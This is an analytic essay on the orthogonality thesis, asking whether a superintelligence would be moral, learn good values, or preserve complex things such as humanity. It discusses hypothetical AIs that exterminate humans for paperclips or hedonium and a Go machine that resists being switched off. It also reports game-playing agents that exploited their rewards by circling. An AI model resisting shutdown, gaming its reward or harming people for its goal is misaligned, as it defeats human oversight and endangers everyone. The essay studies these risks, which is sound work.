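People often do things that they sincerely believe are wrong. Someone may think it wrong to eat meat, feel bad about it, and still order the steak. Dung notes that on many internalist views, other motives can outweigh the moral one. On these views, Bostrom's machine with an overriding desire could believe an act is wrong and still do it.

Suppose a machine gives itself one point for every paperclip, and its moral beliefs make it subtract a million points for every person it kills. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight quadrillion points. If killing them let it make a quintillion more paperclips, the gain would be 125 times the loss, and the machine would kill them despite having a real moral motive not to.

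The blogger says that humans suffer from weakness of will and that fully rational AIs would not. But weakness of will means failing to do what you have concluded you should do. The machine counts the deaths, concludes that the plan is worth it, and acts accordingly, so its will is not weak. To rule out such a machine, a critic would have to show that every rational mind must put morality above everything else it wants. Internalism implies only that moral judgments provide *some* motive, so it does not establish this.

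### What a survey of philosophers can show

These premises are not fringe views. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, for the opinions of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether it can be true:

| Question | Accept or lean toward | Accept or lean toward the opposing view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
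| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

Multiplying 65.35% by 41.18% gives about 27%, which would be the share of metaethicists who accept both realism and internalism only if their opinions on the two questions were unrelated. It is not the chance that the argument is right. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, in which case the true share is below 27%. If the same people answered both questions, the two percentages alone would allow any share from about 7% to about 41%.

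Even the correct share would not be the probability that both views are true. Metaethicists read the same books and learn from one another, so a hundred who agree provide less evidence than a hundred independent judgements would. How much their agreement counts also depends on how often philosophers are right about such questions, which nobody has measured. The figures Dung cites also do not separate internalists who think that moral judgements always motivate from those who think that they motivate only rational people. The argument further requires that a superintelligence would learn the moral truth and that its moral motive would outweigh all its other motives, and the figures cover neither claim.

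Häggström thinks people should give the Tall Order some probability between zero and one. The chance that it is true lowers the risk of a catastrophe but does not eliminate it. He adds that the remaining risk is not tiny, and in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at around 10%.

### When the true morality is bad for humans

Even if all four premises are true and a superintelligence does exactly what is right, whether people would like the result depends on what is right.

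According to classical utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting every being that can feel. If this is the true morality, a superintelligence would look for the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom calls this matter "hedonium" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement, since evolution did not shape them to maximize pleasure.

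Suppose, for illustration, that an average person enjoys one unit of net pleasure per second, and that hedonium made from the same matter would enjoy a thousand. Replacing the person gains 999 units every second. If the killing causes a million units of fear and pain, the gain makes up for it in about 17 minutes, and a superintelligence could probably kill painlessly anyway. The person's wish to go on living counts only to the extent that it affects how much pleasure or pain anyone feels. The superintelligence would therefore replace all eight billion people, and by its own morality, sparing them would be wrong.

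A morality that forbids killing the innocent, whatever the benefits, would instead protect people from this machine. So someone who expects moral truth to keep humans safe needs both the four premises and a view about which morality is true.

Vincent Müller and his coauthor Cannon, whose paper Häggström is answering, admit that the objective morality might call for human extinction, but say this would undermine the spirit of talking about existential "risk". The blogger says that if it is objectively good to kill us, then we should be killed. Dung likewise suggests that in that case we probably ought not to resist a moral superintelligence. Even if they are right about what people ought to do, a parent who wants her children to live still has reason to ask, before anyone builds the machine, whether it would kill them.

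Bostrom considered a compromise in which people would let the machine turn nearly all of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into pleasure-producing hedonium but keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Häggström's analysis implies that this is an option only if the Tall Order is false, so that designers can still choose the machine's values. A superintelligence that had to obey classical utilitarianism would convert the Milky Way too.

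A critic could close the gap between true morality and what humans endorse by defining morality as whatever humans would endorse after careful reflection. But moral truths would then be facts about human attitudes, and it is hard to see why such facts would have to motivate a mind that does not share those attitudes.

### How Yudkowsky gave up a view of this kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known defenders of the orthogonality thesis, once held the opposite view. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical essay from 2008, he recalls thinking that people who told him intelligence had nothing to do with being good were in denial. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

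By 1997 he had an argument for building a superintelligence, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility could not affect any decision. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to do so. He thought anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was saying either that this would be right or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

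Looking back, he found many flaws in this. One was to assume that outcomes must be worth zero to cancel out. If everything were worth 100, no choice would be better than any other, even though life would be full of meaning. A deeper mistake was to think that "should" compels any mind that works it out. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to move every possible mind would be what humans mean by "right".

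Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what looked like a small problem, which he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. The problem was that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, whom Yudkowsky did not want to betray because Atkins was funding his work. He therefore started to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to think in technical detail about how to put a morality into a machine.

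Yudkowsky made the final break while writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says the story led him to the general idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He saw that such a process would steer toward whatever scored highest under its scoring rule, and that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Yudkowsky and Ruby date this last step to 2003 in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*.

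Yudkowsky later made the rejection of his old view part of the orthogonality thesis. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted a list in which Yudkowsky spells out the thesis and includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the other claims too full of jargon to be sure about. If Dung is right, Yudkowsky did not need to reject internalism, because even if it were true, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and still kill.

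## The argument that learning and reasoning bring good values with them

Some critics expect a superintelligence to have good values because they think a mind capable enough to be dangerous would also question its goals, or could not have learned so much without picking up decent values. Neither argument depends on the idea that moral truths motivate anyone who learns them.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

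Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for AI risk to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises of the argument for AI risk but think that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The same kind of mistake would let someone argue that no feather is dark, because feathers are light and what is light cannot be dark.

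In the first premise, a superintelligence has more of the intelligence humans have, in virtually every field. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they think it includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. In the second premise, intelligence is only instrumental, so it doesn't include questioning a goal and could plausibly serve any goal. If each premise is true only in its own sense of "intelligence", the two together don't support the conclusion.

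One way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, so a far more capable mind should be able to do the same. A defender would have to claim that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would fail to act on the revised ones. Humans sometimes do reflect, revise and act, so Müller and Cannon think any of these claims would need substantial new arguments.

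The other repair is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense both times. Programs that play Go better than any human threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. In stories about AI risk, a game-playing machine becomes dangerous when it starts to consider more, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Häggström's Go machine comes from Müller and Cannon, who call it AlphaGo+++ and list the thoughts it can and cannot have in these stories. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it cannot think that winning by better play is more honorable, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. They argue that a machine able to notice its off switch should also be able to notice that its goal may not be worth pursuing.

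Häggström answers that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could consider every thought on the list, since humans can, but it would not necessarily accept them. If the machine takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", it will deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and this won't be a failure of intelligence.

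He agrees that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though he thinks nobody knows how often. But he expects it to change that goal only in rare situations. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

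This reply does deal with the charge of equivocation. A mind can be "general" in the range of things it can handle or in its readiness to question its own goals, and humans could lose control of a machine that was general only in the first way. A machine that could predict people, markets and armies in order to win at Go would be very hard to stop, even if it never questioned the goal of winning. The division of the list isn't arbitrary either, because the off switch affects how many games the machine wins and the honor of winning fairly does not. One item belongs on both sides. Stabbing a human hurts them, and the machine might need this ordinary fact to predict what the human will do, but it is a further claim that the machine should therefore avoid stabbing them.

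Häggström's reply does not show that a superintelligence would have a fixed final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not discover a more fundamental measure of value and switch to a worthier goal. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up, not simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending.

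### Goals that a machine has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show, from premises that Bostrom accepts, that most goals could not be fixed from the start.

The goal "maximize paperclips" leaves much undefined. The machine would need to know whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometers long or exists only in a computer simulation. It would also need to know whether a clip still counts once all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into more clips. If clips have to be useful, the machine is much less threatening. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. Bostrom proposes a similar approach to giving a machine human values.

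It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that mining ore is a good instrumental goal by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. If it checks its final goal against another standard, then that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it changes its final goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary, and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) puts it first among the philosophical problems with teaching human values to a machine.

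Yet people do seem to reason their way to new final goals. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, most readers think he has improved as well as changed. Even if he always wanted happiness, that goal is so vague that there is no sharp line between working out what it consists of and finding a better way to get it. Petersen suggests that coherence, or how well people's beliefs and desires fit together, guides them in such cases. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide a change of goals but is too formal to be a goal itself.

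He finds this kind of reasoning in a design that Bostrom favors, in which the machine weights many possible scoring rules by the probability that each is right. The score of an outcome w is the sum of P(U | w) × U(w) over all the candidate rules U. Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to the rule that only usable paperclips count, and 30% to the rule that anything shaped like a paperclip counts. A plan to make a billion useless clips scores 300 million, while a plan to make 400 million usable ones, which count under either rule, scores 400 million. The machine therefore makes the usable clips.

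The result depends on where the 70% comes from. Designers would have to give the machine a criterion for judging which scoring rule is right, and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify one. If the criterion is what the designers meant, the machine had the goal of doing what they meant from the start and learned only the details. That would be a success for the designers, but it would not show that learning produces good goals by itself.

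Petersen doesn't claim that coherence is enough to make a mind good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, responding to Korsgaard, pointed out that there could apparently be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen therefore adds claims about what a self is. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined a woman called Hortense with the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit had described. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To make sure the operation happens, she would have to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

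Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp difference between a future self and a descendant, so it will want both to carry on its goals. The machine is likewise a kind of descendant of its builders, so it should interpret its goal in light of theirs, and they presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use. Even a builder who made the machine for revenge would have inherited her goals from other people. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals as coherently as it could, and Petersen thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

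The backward step is the weakest. An agent has a reason to want descendants who share its goals, because they will help achieve them, but it has no similar reason to adopt its ancestors' goals. A woman can write a will that controls what her grandchildren do with her money without caring how her own grandfather would have spent it. A machine that was unsure what "paperclip" meant might treat its builders' intentions as good evidence, but only if it was already trying to find out what they meant.

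Petersen also allows for an exception. Perhaps programmers could specify one paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and tell the machine to make as many copies as possible. If a goal this simple could drive a superintelligence, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

### What a mind must value in order to learn

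A mind might also need certain values before it could learn much. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explores the hypothesis that there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical features of a situation, such as harm and unfairness. If it exists, engineers could not easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

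Railton's main evidence is how infants learn. A baby has to trust her eyes and ears before she has proof that they are reliable, because she can only check them by using them. She must also trust people before she knows who deserves it, or she will never have the experiences that would teach her. By nine months, infants can tell what other people are trying to do, and in their second year they help strangers finish tasks without being offered a reward. Three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rules if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Railton thinks ordinary learning can explain much of this. To predict other people well, a child has to represent what they want as distinct from what she wants, and treating them ethically requires the same ability.

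Railton grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time, though he cites research that links psychopathy to poor attention and planning. But taking advantage of a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one. Two-year-old humans are reportedly about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, and Railton credits much of humans' later achievement to cooperation. Likewise, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each kept it for their own advantage.

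This may well explain why knowledge and decency tend to grow together in children, but a superintelligence could learn in other ways. It could read what human communities have already found out, or thousands of copies of it could share what they learned with one another and care about no one else. A con artist also needs to know what his victims want as much as a friend does. Railton describes an ethical machine as one that models other people's goals and gives those goals weight for their own sake. A highly intelligent machine would probably have to model those goals, but he doesn't show that it would have to give them any weight.

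In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues more broadly that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness has come to stand for poison. A bat's echolocation picks out insects to chase and obstacles to avoid. Neither animal first builds a neutral picture of the world and then decides what matters in it.

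These values serve survival and reproduction and are not moral values. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness. Even if every intelligent mind must have values, it doesn't follow that those values must be kind.

Heylighen's case against the paperclip maximizer relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible facts and actions are relevant. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system needs values to filter out what it can ignore. Heylighen thinks that a machine with only one goal would lack such a filter and get lost among the possibilities. It could never list everything that might obstruct paperclip production, from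 termites to meteorites, let alone plan for all of it.

But a filter can serve a bad goal as easily as a good one. A chess program learns which positions tend to lead to a win and concentrates on those instead of examining every possible game. A paperclip maximizer could learn in the same way which plans tend to lead to paperclips, and it would only have to remove enough of the important obstacles. A machine devoted to saving lives would face just as many possibilities and need a filter just as much.

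Heylighen has a better argument about language models. He thinks they absorb the values of the people who wrote the enormous amounts of text they learn from, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. If he is right, this restraint comes from the training text, and an equally intelligent system developed another way might not have it. He also says that developers must train models to refuse requests for help with making bombs, which suggests that the values absorbed from the text are not enough. And he warns that if AI systems could copy themselves and compete, they might evolve values that conflict with ours, and those values would make them dangerous.

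### Understanding morality and wanting to follow it

Dung replies to Railton, and to Müller and Cannon, that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it allows any connection between intelligence and moral reasoning, however close. Like the amoralist professor of ethics, a superintelligence might be excellent at working out what it ought to do but have no wish to do it. Dung agrees with Häggström that it would usually have no motive to change its final goal.

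One objection is that humans do change their final goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This seems doubtful, since people have starved themselves for a cause. He also suggests that AI may differ from humans. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. Some systems trained on video games learned to keep going round in circles because that earned them points, and greater skill did not make them pursue anything more sensible.

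According to Dung, to refute the thesis a critic must show that a mind needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks his opponents don't attempt this, but Railton comes close when he argues that infants could not learn much without curiosity and a readiness to trust. Railton gives no reason, however, to think that a machine would also need to care about other people's welfare. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence with almost any reward, as they can with a video game.

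The critics' best reply is that Dung and Häggström both assume a goal that is separate from the reasoner and used to judge every proposed change. Müller and Cannon point out that the standard theory of rational choice deals at length with revising beliefs but hardly at all with revising goals, though its mathematics doesn't rule out revising goals. Heylighen adds that humans have no single scoring rule. A hungry person eats without restraint and later remembers that she wanted to lose weight. If a superintelligence had a similar mixture of partly conflicting values, it would have no single goal by which to reject every change, and reflection might change those values a good deal.

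This is a fair criticism of the idea of a machine that judges everything by its effect on the number of paperclips. But if no goal is fixed, a mind has to reflect using whatever mixture of values it already has, and that mixture may be bad.

Gibbard's Caligula shows how a ruler's goals could become more coherent and more impartial, yet leave his subjects worse off. Suppose he begins with conflicting desires. He wants people to suffer, but he also enjoys quick executions, spares his friends and likes to hear the crowd cheer. He then sets out to make these desires consistent. He sees that quick executions end the suffering too soon, so he abolishes them and hires doctors to keep his prisoners alive. He notices that he spares his friends only because he knows them, although they can suffer as much as anyone, so he stops sparing them. He courts the crowd only as far as he needs its obedience.

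A Caligula with a few cruel impulses and many kind ones might have used the same method to reason the cruelty away instead, so the result depends on the values he started with. Teaching the cruel Caligula Petersen's lesson that there is no sharp line between oneself and other people would not help either. He would train successors to carry on his work, and once they could manage without him, he would see no reason to exempt himself from the suffering.

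## Whether a superintelligence would value complexity

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis predict that a superintelligence would prefer a rich and varied world to a uniform one, such as a universe of identical paperclips. This is a more modest claim than that it would become moral. Human beings might then survive because they are complicated, even if the machine did not care about their welfare.

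### Who expects this, and why

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for a link between intelligence and goals in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Goertzel allowed that Bostrom's thesis may be true but asked who cares about possibility "in principle". He proposed an interdependency thesis instead: "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent." He meant that some goals are much more common than others at each level of intelligence. He thought it really unlikely that a superintelligence would have a goal as stupid as tiling the cosmos with Mickey Mice. The interdependency thesis contradicts only the independence version of the orthogonality thesis.

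Goertzel's main example was Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The calculation is simple and doesn't need a superintelligence, so Goertzel expected that such a machine would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal once it was connected to the real world. Muehlhauser answered that he did not see why a machine would decide that its own final goal was stupid, or why it would then change that goal. One reader added that pi is a bad example of a dull goal, because people happily spend their lives looking for patterns in the digits, proving theorems about them, inventing faster algorithms and building supercomputers to run them. A machine that wanted ever more digits could use all the intelligence it had.

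Goertzel ended the exchange by admitting that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition". In 2025 he published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that a mind able to improve itself would "naturally tend toward complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability rather than monomaniacal optimization". He concedes that a superintelligence could in theory combine narrow goals with a deep understanding of the universe, but sees no rational reason to think this likely.

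He gives two reasons. The first is that builders will start with some version of human values rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. In that case, the values would come from the builders rather than from intelligence. The second is that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. His evidence for this is mostly a comparison of mammals with simpler animals.

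Even if self-improvement makes a mind more complex, the mind need not value complexity. A company's supply chains, accounts and software become more complicated as it grows, though its owners may still want only profit. A paperclip maximizer might likewise need a very complex mind to run its mines and factories.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has worked since 1990 on machines that get a reward for learning something new. He expects advanced AIs to be curious scientists. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that they will at first be "fascinated by life" and by their own origins in human civilization. The Hindu summarized his view in the headline *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017).

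Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, bases a plan for AI safety on a similar idea. In April 2023 he told Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", which Fortune (2023) describes as a ChatGPT rival meant to seek the truth and understand the universe. He thought such an AI "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Mars is kind of boring because it has only rocks, and that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops.

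Musk repeated the argument to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. In an edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that a curious AI would naturally treat human civilization as a valuable specimen, because a humanity living on several planets would contain far more information than a dead universe. He also says that people could not give orders to a mind a million times more capable than theirs, and that it would probably keep its distance and watch them, much as people leave chimpanzees alone in a nature reserve.

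Most of this is a claim about what builders should put into a machine. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* reports that Musk has called curiosity about deeper truth and the appreciation of beauty the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot. He told Patel that these were only probabilities and that an AI might not keep to its mission. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept all of these claims.

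Musk comes closer to a claim of convergence when he says that nobody can discover new physics without being rigorously truth-seeking, because a rocket with a design error will blow up. This is a good reason to expect accurate beliefs about rockets from any capable machine, including a paperclip maximizer, which would want them as a means to more paperclips. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, and that this was no reason to want them to become more powerful. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system do their physics within it, and so conceded that good physics can serve bad ends.

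### Which complexity?

People mean different things when they call a rainforest, a tax code or a tangled fishing line complex. Mathematicians and physicists have proposed several exact definitions of complexity, and a machine that valued complexity under one definition might behave very differently from a machine that used another.

The best-known measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. A million zeros score low because a short program can print "0" a million times. A million digits of pi also score low because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin flips almost always scores close to the maximum for its length, because usually no program that outputs it is much shorter than the record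 itself.

Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity because very few random records can be compressed much. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible records of n coin flips, but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program outputs at most one record, so fewer than one record in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Similarly, specifying the exact position of every atom generally takes more bits for a cloud of hot gas than for living bodies made of the same atoms, so a machine that valued this kind of complexity would have a reason to vaporize people.

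In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program, or one nearly as short, needs to produce the object. A million zeros are shallow because the program finishes almost at once. A list of random coin flips is also shallow, because its program contains the list and only has to print it. An object is deep if producing it from even its best short description takes a lot of computation. Living things are plausibly deep, since they are the product of billions of years of evolution. But depth doesn't require life, since a computer's memory could also be very deep after the computer had worked on a hard mathematical problem for long enough.

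*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* proposes a goal for a superintelligence that brings people into the formula. The machine would maximize

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

where u is a description of the universe and h is a description of humanity at the time when the designers set the goal. D(u) is the universe's logical depth, and D(u/h) is its depth for someone who already has the description of humanity. The difference is large if having h saves a great deal of calculation, which should favor a universe with a lot of humanity in it. But a thorough record of humanity would also raise the score. Calculating the record from nothing would take a very long time, while copying it from h would take almost none, and the formula does not require that anyone in the record still be alive.

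Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd developed, is closer to what people usually mean by complexity. It is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is accidental. A million zeros have one simple regularity and coin flips have hardly any, so both score low. A language or an ecosystem has many, so it scores high. But somebody has to decide what counts as a regularity. A poem's rhyme scheme surely does, but it is less clear whether the choice of each word does.

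The measures give quite different rankings of four texts, each a million characters long:

| Text | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter repeated | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Letters drawn at random | Highest | Very low | Very low |
| The digits of pi | Very low | Higher, since a program has to calculate them | Very low |
| Part of an encyclopedia | Middling | Probably high, since its contents took a long history to produce | High, if its facts count as regularities |

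None of these measures singles out human beings. Effective complexity comes closest, but a coral reef or a civilization of very different machines would also score well. Eight billion people share most of their regularities, such as their anatomy, so a machine that wanted to preserve those regularities could keep a few thousand people and lose little.

All three measures also score a description of a thing. A machine's complete scan of a woman's body and brain would be as complex as she is, whether she was alive or dead. Whether she is happy, or conscious at all, affects the score only by changing the pattern.

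### How interest in a thing fades

Schmidhuber's theory avoids the problem with random noise because it rewards a machine for learning, and a machine can't learn anything from noise. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a machine that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for ways to store the same observations in fewer bits. Each time it finds one, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It then chooses actions that it predicts will bring more of this reward.

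Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as one example of what he calls compression progress. Someone who knows the law can store it once and then record only a few details about each falling apple, instead of recording every apple's path separately, which saves many bits. He calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

The machine would find something interesting only if it contained patterns that the machine had not yet learned but could learn. A room that is always dark would bore it, because it would soon predict everything it saw and have nothing left to learn. White noise on a screen would also bore it, because it could not predict any of it, however long it watched.

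It follows that interest in any fixed set of observations must run out. Suppose the machine has stored a million bits about the life of a village. It works out the daily routines and shrinks the record to 400,000 bits, for a reward of 600,000. It then learns who is related to whom and shrinks the record to 250,000 bits, for a reward of 150,000. Learning some finer habits saves another 10,000. If the remaining 240,000 bits have no pattern, the record can never bring any more reward. In general, each pattern brings a reward only once, and the rewards add up to L<sub>0</sub> − L<sub>T</sub>, where L<sub>0</sub> is the length of the record at the start and L<sub>T</sub> is its length at the end. The total therefore can't be more than the original length.

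Schmidhuber accepts this consequence. He tells Lex Fridman that AIs will be fascinated by life, but a few sentences later he says, "Once they understand it, they lose interest." He expects them to turn to other AIs, and he regards their lack of interest as a sort of protection for humans. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he compares humans to ants, which people don't set out to kill just for being less intelligent. His theory therefore predicts fascination followed by indifference, and it doesn't support the hope that curiosity will make a superintelligence value humanity permanently.

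A machine might also find an easier source of reward than the living world. At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky suggested to Schmidhuber that such a machine would build devices that encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveal the key. Until the key appears, the stream looks like noise and takes up a lot of storage. The machine can then compress it to almost nothing, earning a large reward from something much less rich than a rainforest. Each device could have a new key, so the machine could keep earning rewards this way. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the general point that not everything "interesting" by Schmidhuber's definition is interesting to humans.

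### How much exploring an efficient mind needs

A critic could answer that some taste for variety comes with intelligence, because every intelligent agent has to explore, since it can't know in advance which methods work best. Schmidhuber argues that curiosity is so useful to an agent with limited computing power and rare rewards that designers should build it in. But it is unclear how much variety an agent needs if it explores only in order to get something else.

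Imagine a slot machine with two levers. One pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the player does not know which is which. She has to try both, but every pull of the worse lever costs her a tenth of a win on average. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how little of this testing a good player can do. If her strategy works well whatever the true odds are, then over a long run of n pulls she must expect to pull the worse lever at least about

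ln(n) / d times, where d = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The number d measures how much she learns from each pull of the 50% lever about whether it is really a 60% lever. It is small here because the two levers are hard to tell apart. For a million pulls, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, and dividing by 0.0204 gives about 677. Some known strategies come close to this limit in the long run.

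An efficient player would therefore spend less than a tenth of one percent of her time on the worse lever, and would lose about 68 wins out of an expected 600,000 by doing so. If she enjoyed variety and divided her time equally, she would lose 50,000. The need to explore also falls quickly. If she went on to a billion pulls, the formula would call for only about 338 more tries of the worse lever over the next 999 million.

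The figure of 677 is approximate, because the formula describes the long run. The formula also assumes that the odds never change. If they drifted, the player would have to keep checking, and the real world is surely closer to that case. Even with fixed odds she never stops exploring, because ln(n) keeps growing. The critic is therefore right that intelligence brings some exploration, but the player explores only to win more. If she were sure that the worse lever would stay worse, she would never pull it again.

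Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, makes the same point without the mathematics. He expects a paperclip maximizer to spend a lot on research at first, then less as new discoveries become rarer, and to spend the rest of time making paperclips by the best method it has found, without getting bored. People are different because they have come to want novelty for its own sake. Boredom may have evolved because it made them explore, but they now dislike repetition even when exploring gains them nothing, just as they enjoy sex when they are using birth control. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* gives a compatible account, in which boredom helps an organism decide when to try something new, and seeking information may have acquired a value of its own.

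Human boredom is also selective. Yudkowsky notes that people do not tire of breathing, and few tire of learning from experience, but nobody wants to play one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time, even with a few pixels recolored. He imagines aliens without this kind of boredom, who find the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and play it forever. One of his readers doubted that even humans care so much about novelty, because many are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. If that is right, it strengthens Yudkowsky's case, since a taste that varies so much among people is unlikely to be one every intelligent mind must have.

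A superintelligence might still value variety. Designers could give it Schmidhuber's reward, or training on human writing might produce something similar by accident.

### Valuing complexity and keeping people

Even a superintelligence that valued complexity for its own sake might not preserve the complex things that already exist. A Victorian naturalist could love the variety of butterflies and still kill thousands of them for his collection. A superintelligence could keep people only until it had studied and understood them, or keep scans of them instead. It could also alter them, or use their atoms to make something more complex.

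The most developed argument that a superintelligence would leave people alone is in *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay whose author calls it speculative. The essay argues that a superintelligence would want to become more intelligent whatever its final goal, and that to do so it must find new patterns in the world. Simulations can't supply these because they only work out the consequences of what the machine already knows. Most of the universe is empty space and gas, while life on Earth and human civilization are the largest known stores of unfamiliar patterns. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might meet a rival that makes screwdrivers, and a pattern it had learned from humans could decide the contest. The essay concludes that a superintelligence would therefore spare humanity and interfere as little as possible, to avoid spoiling its data.

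This argument treats people purely as a means. The essay compares humanity to Potosí, the silver mine in Bolivia, an unfortunate choice because people value a mine for what they can take out of it. The essay also seems to dismiss simulations too quickly. Its example is a program that plays chess against itself. Programs trained this way learned nothing about the world outside chess, as the essay says, but they became far better than any human player, so working out the consequences of what you know can be worth a great deal.

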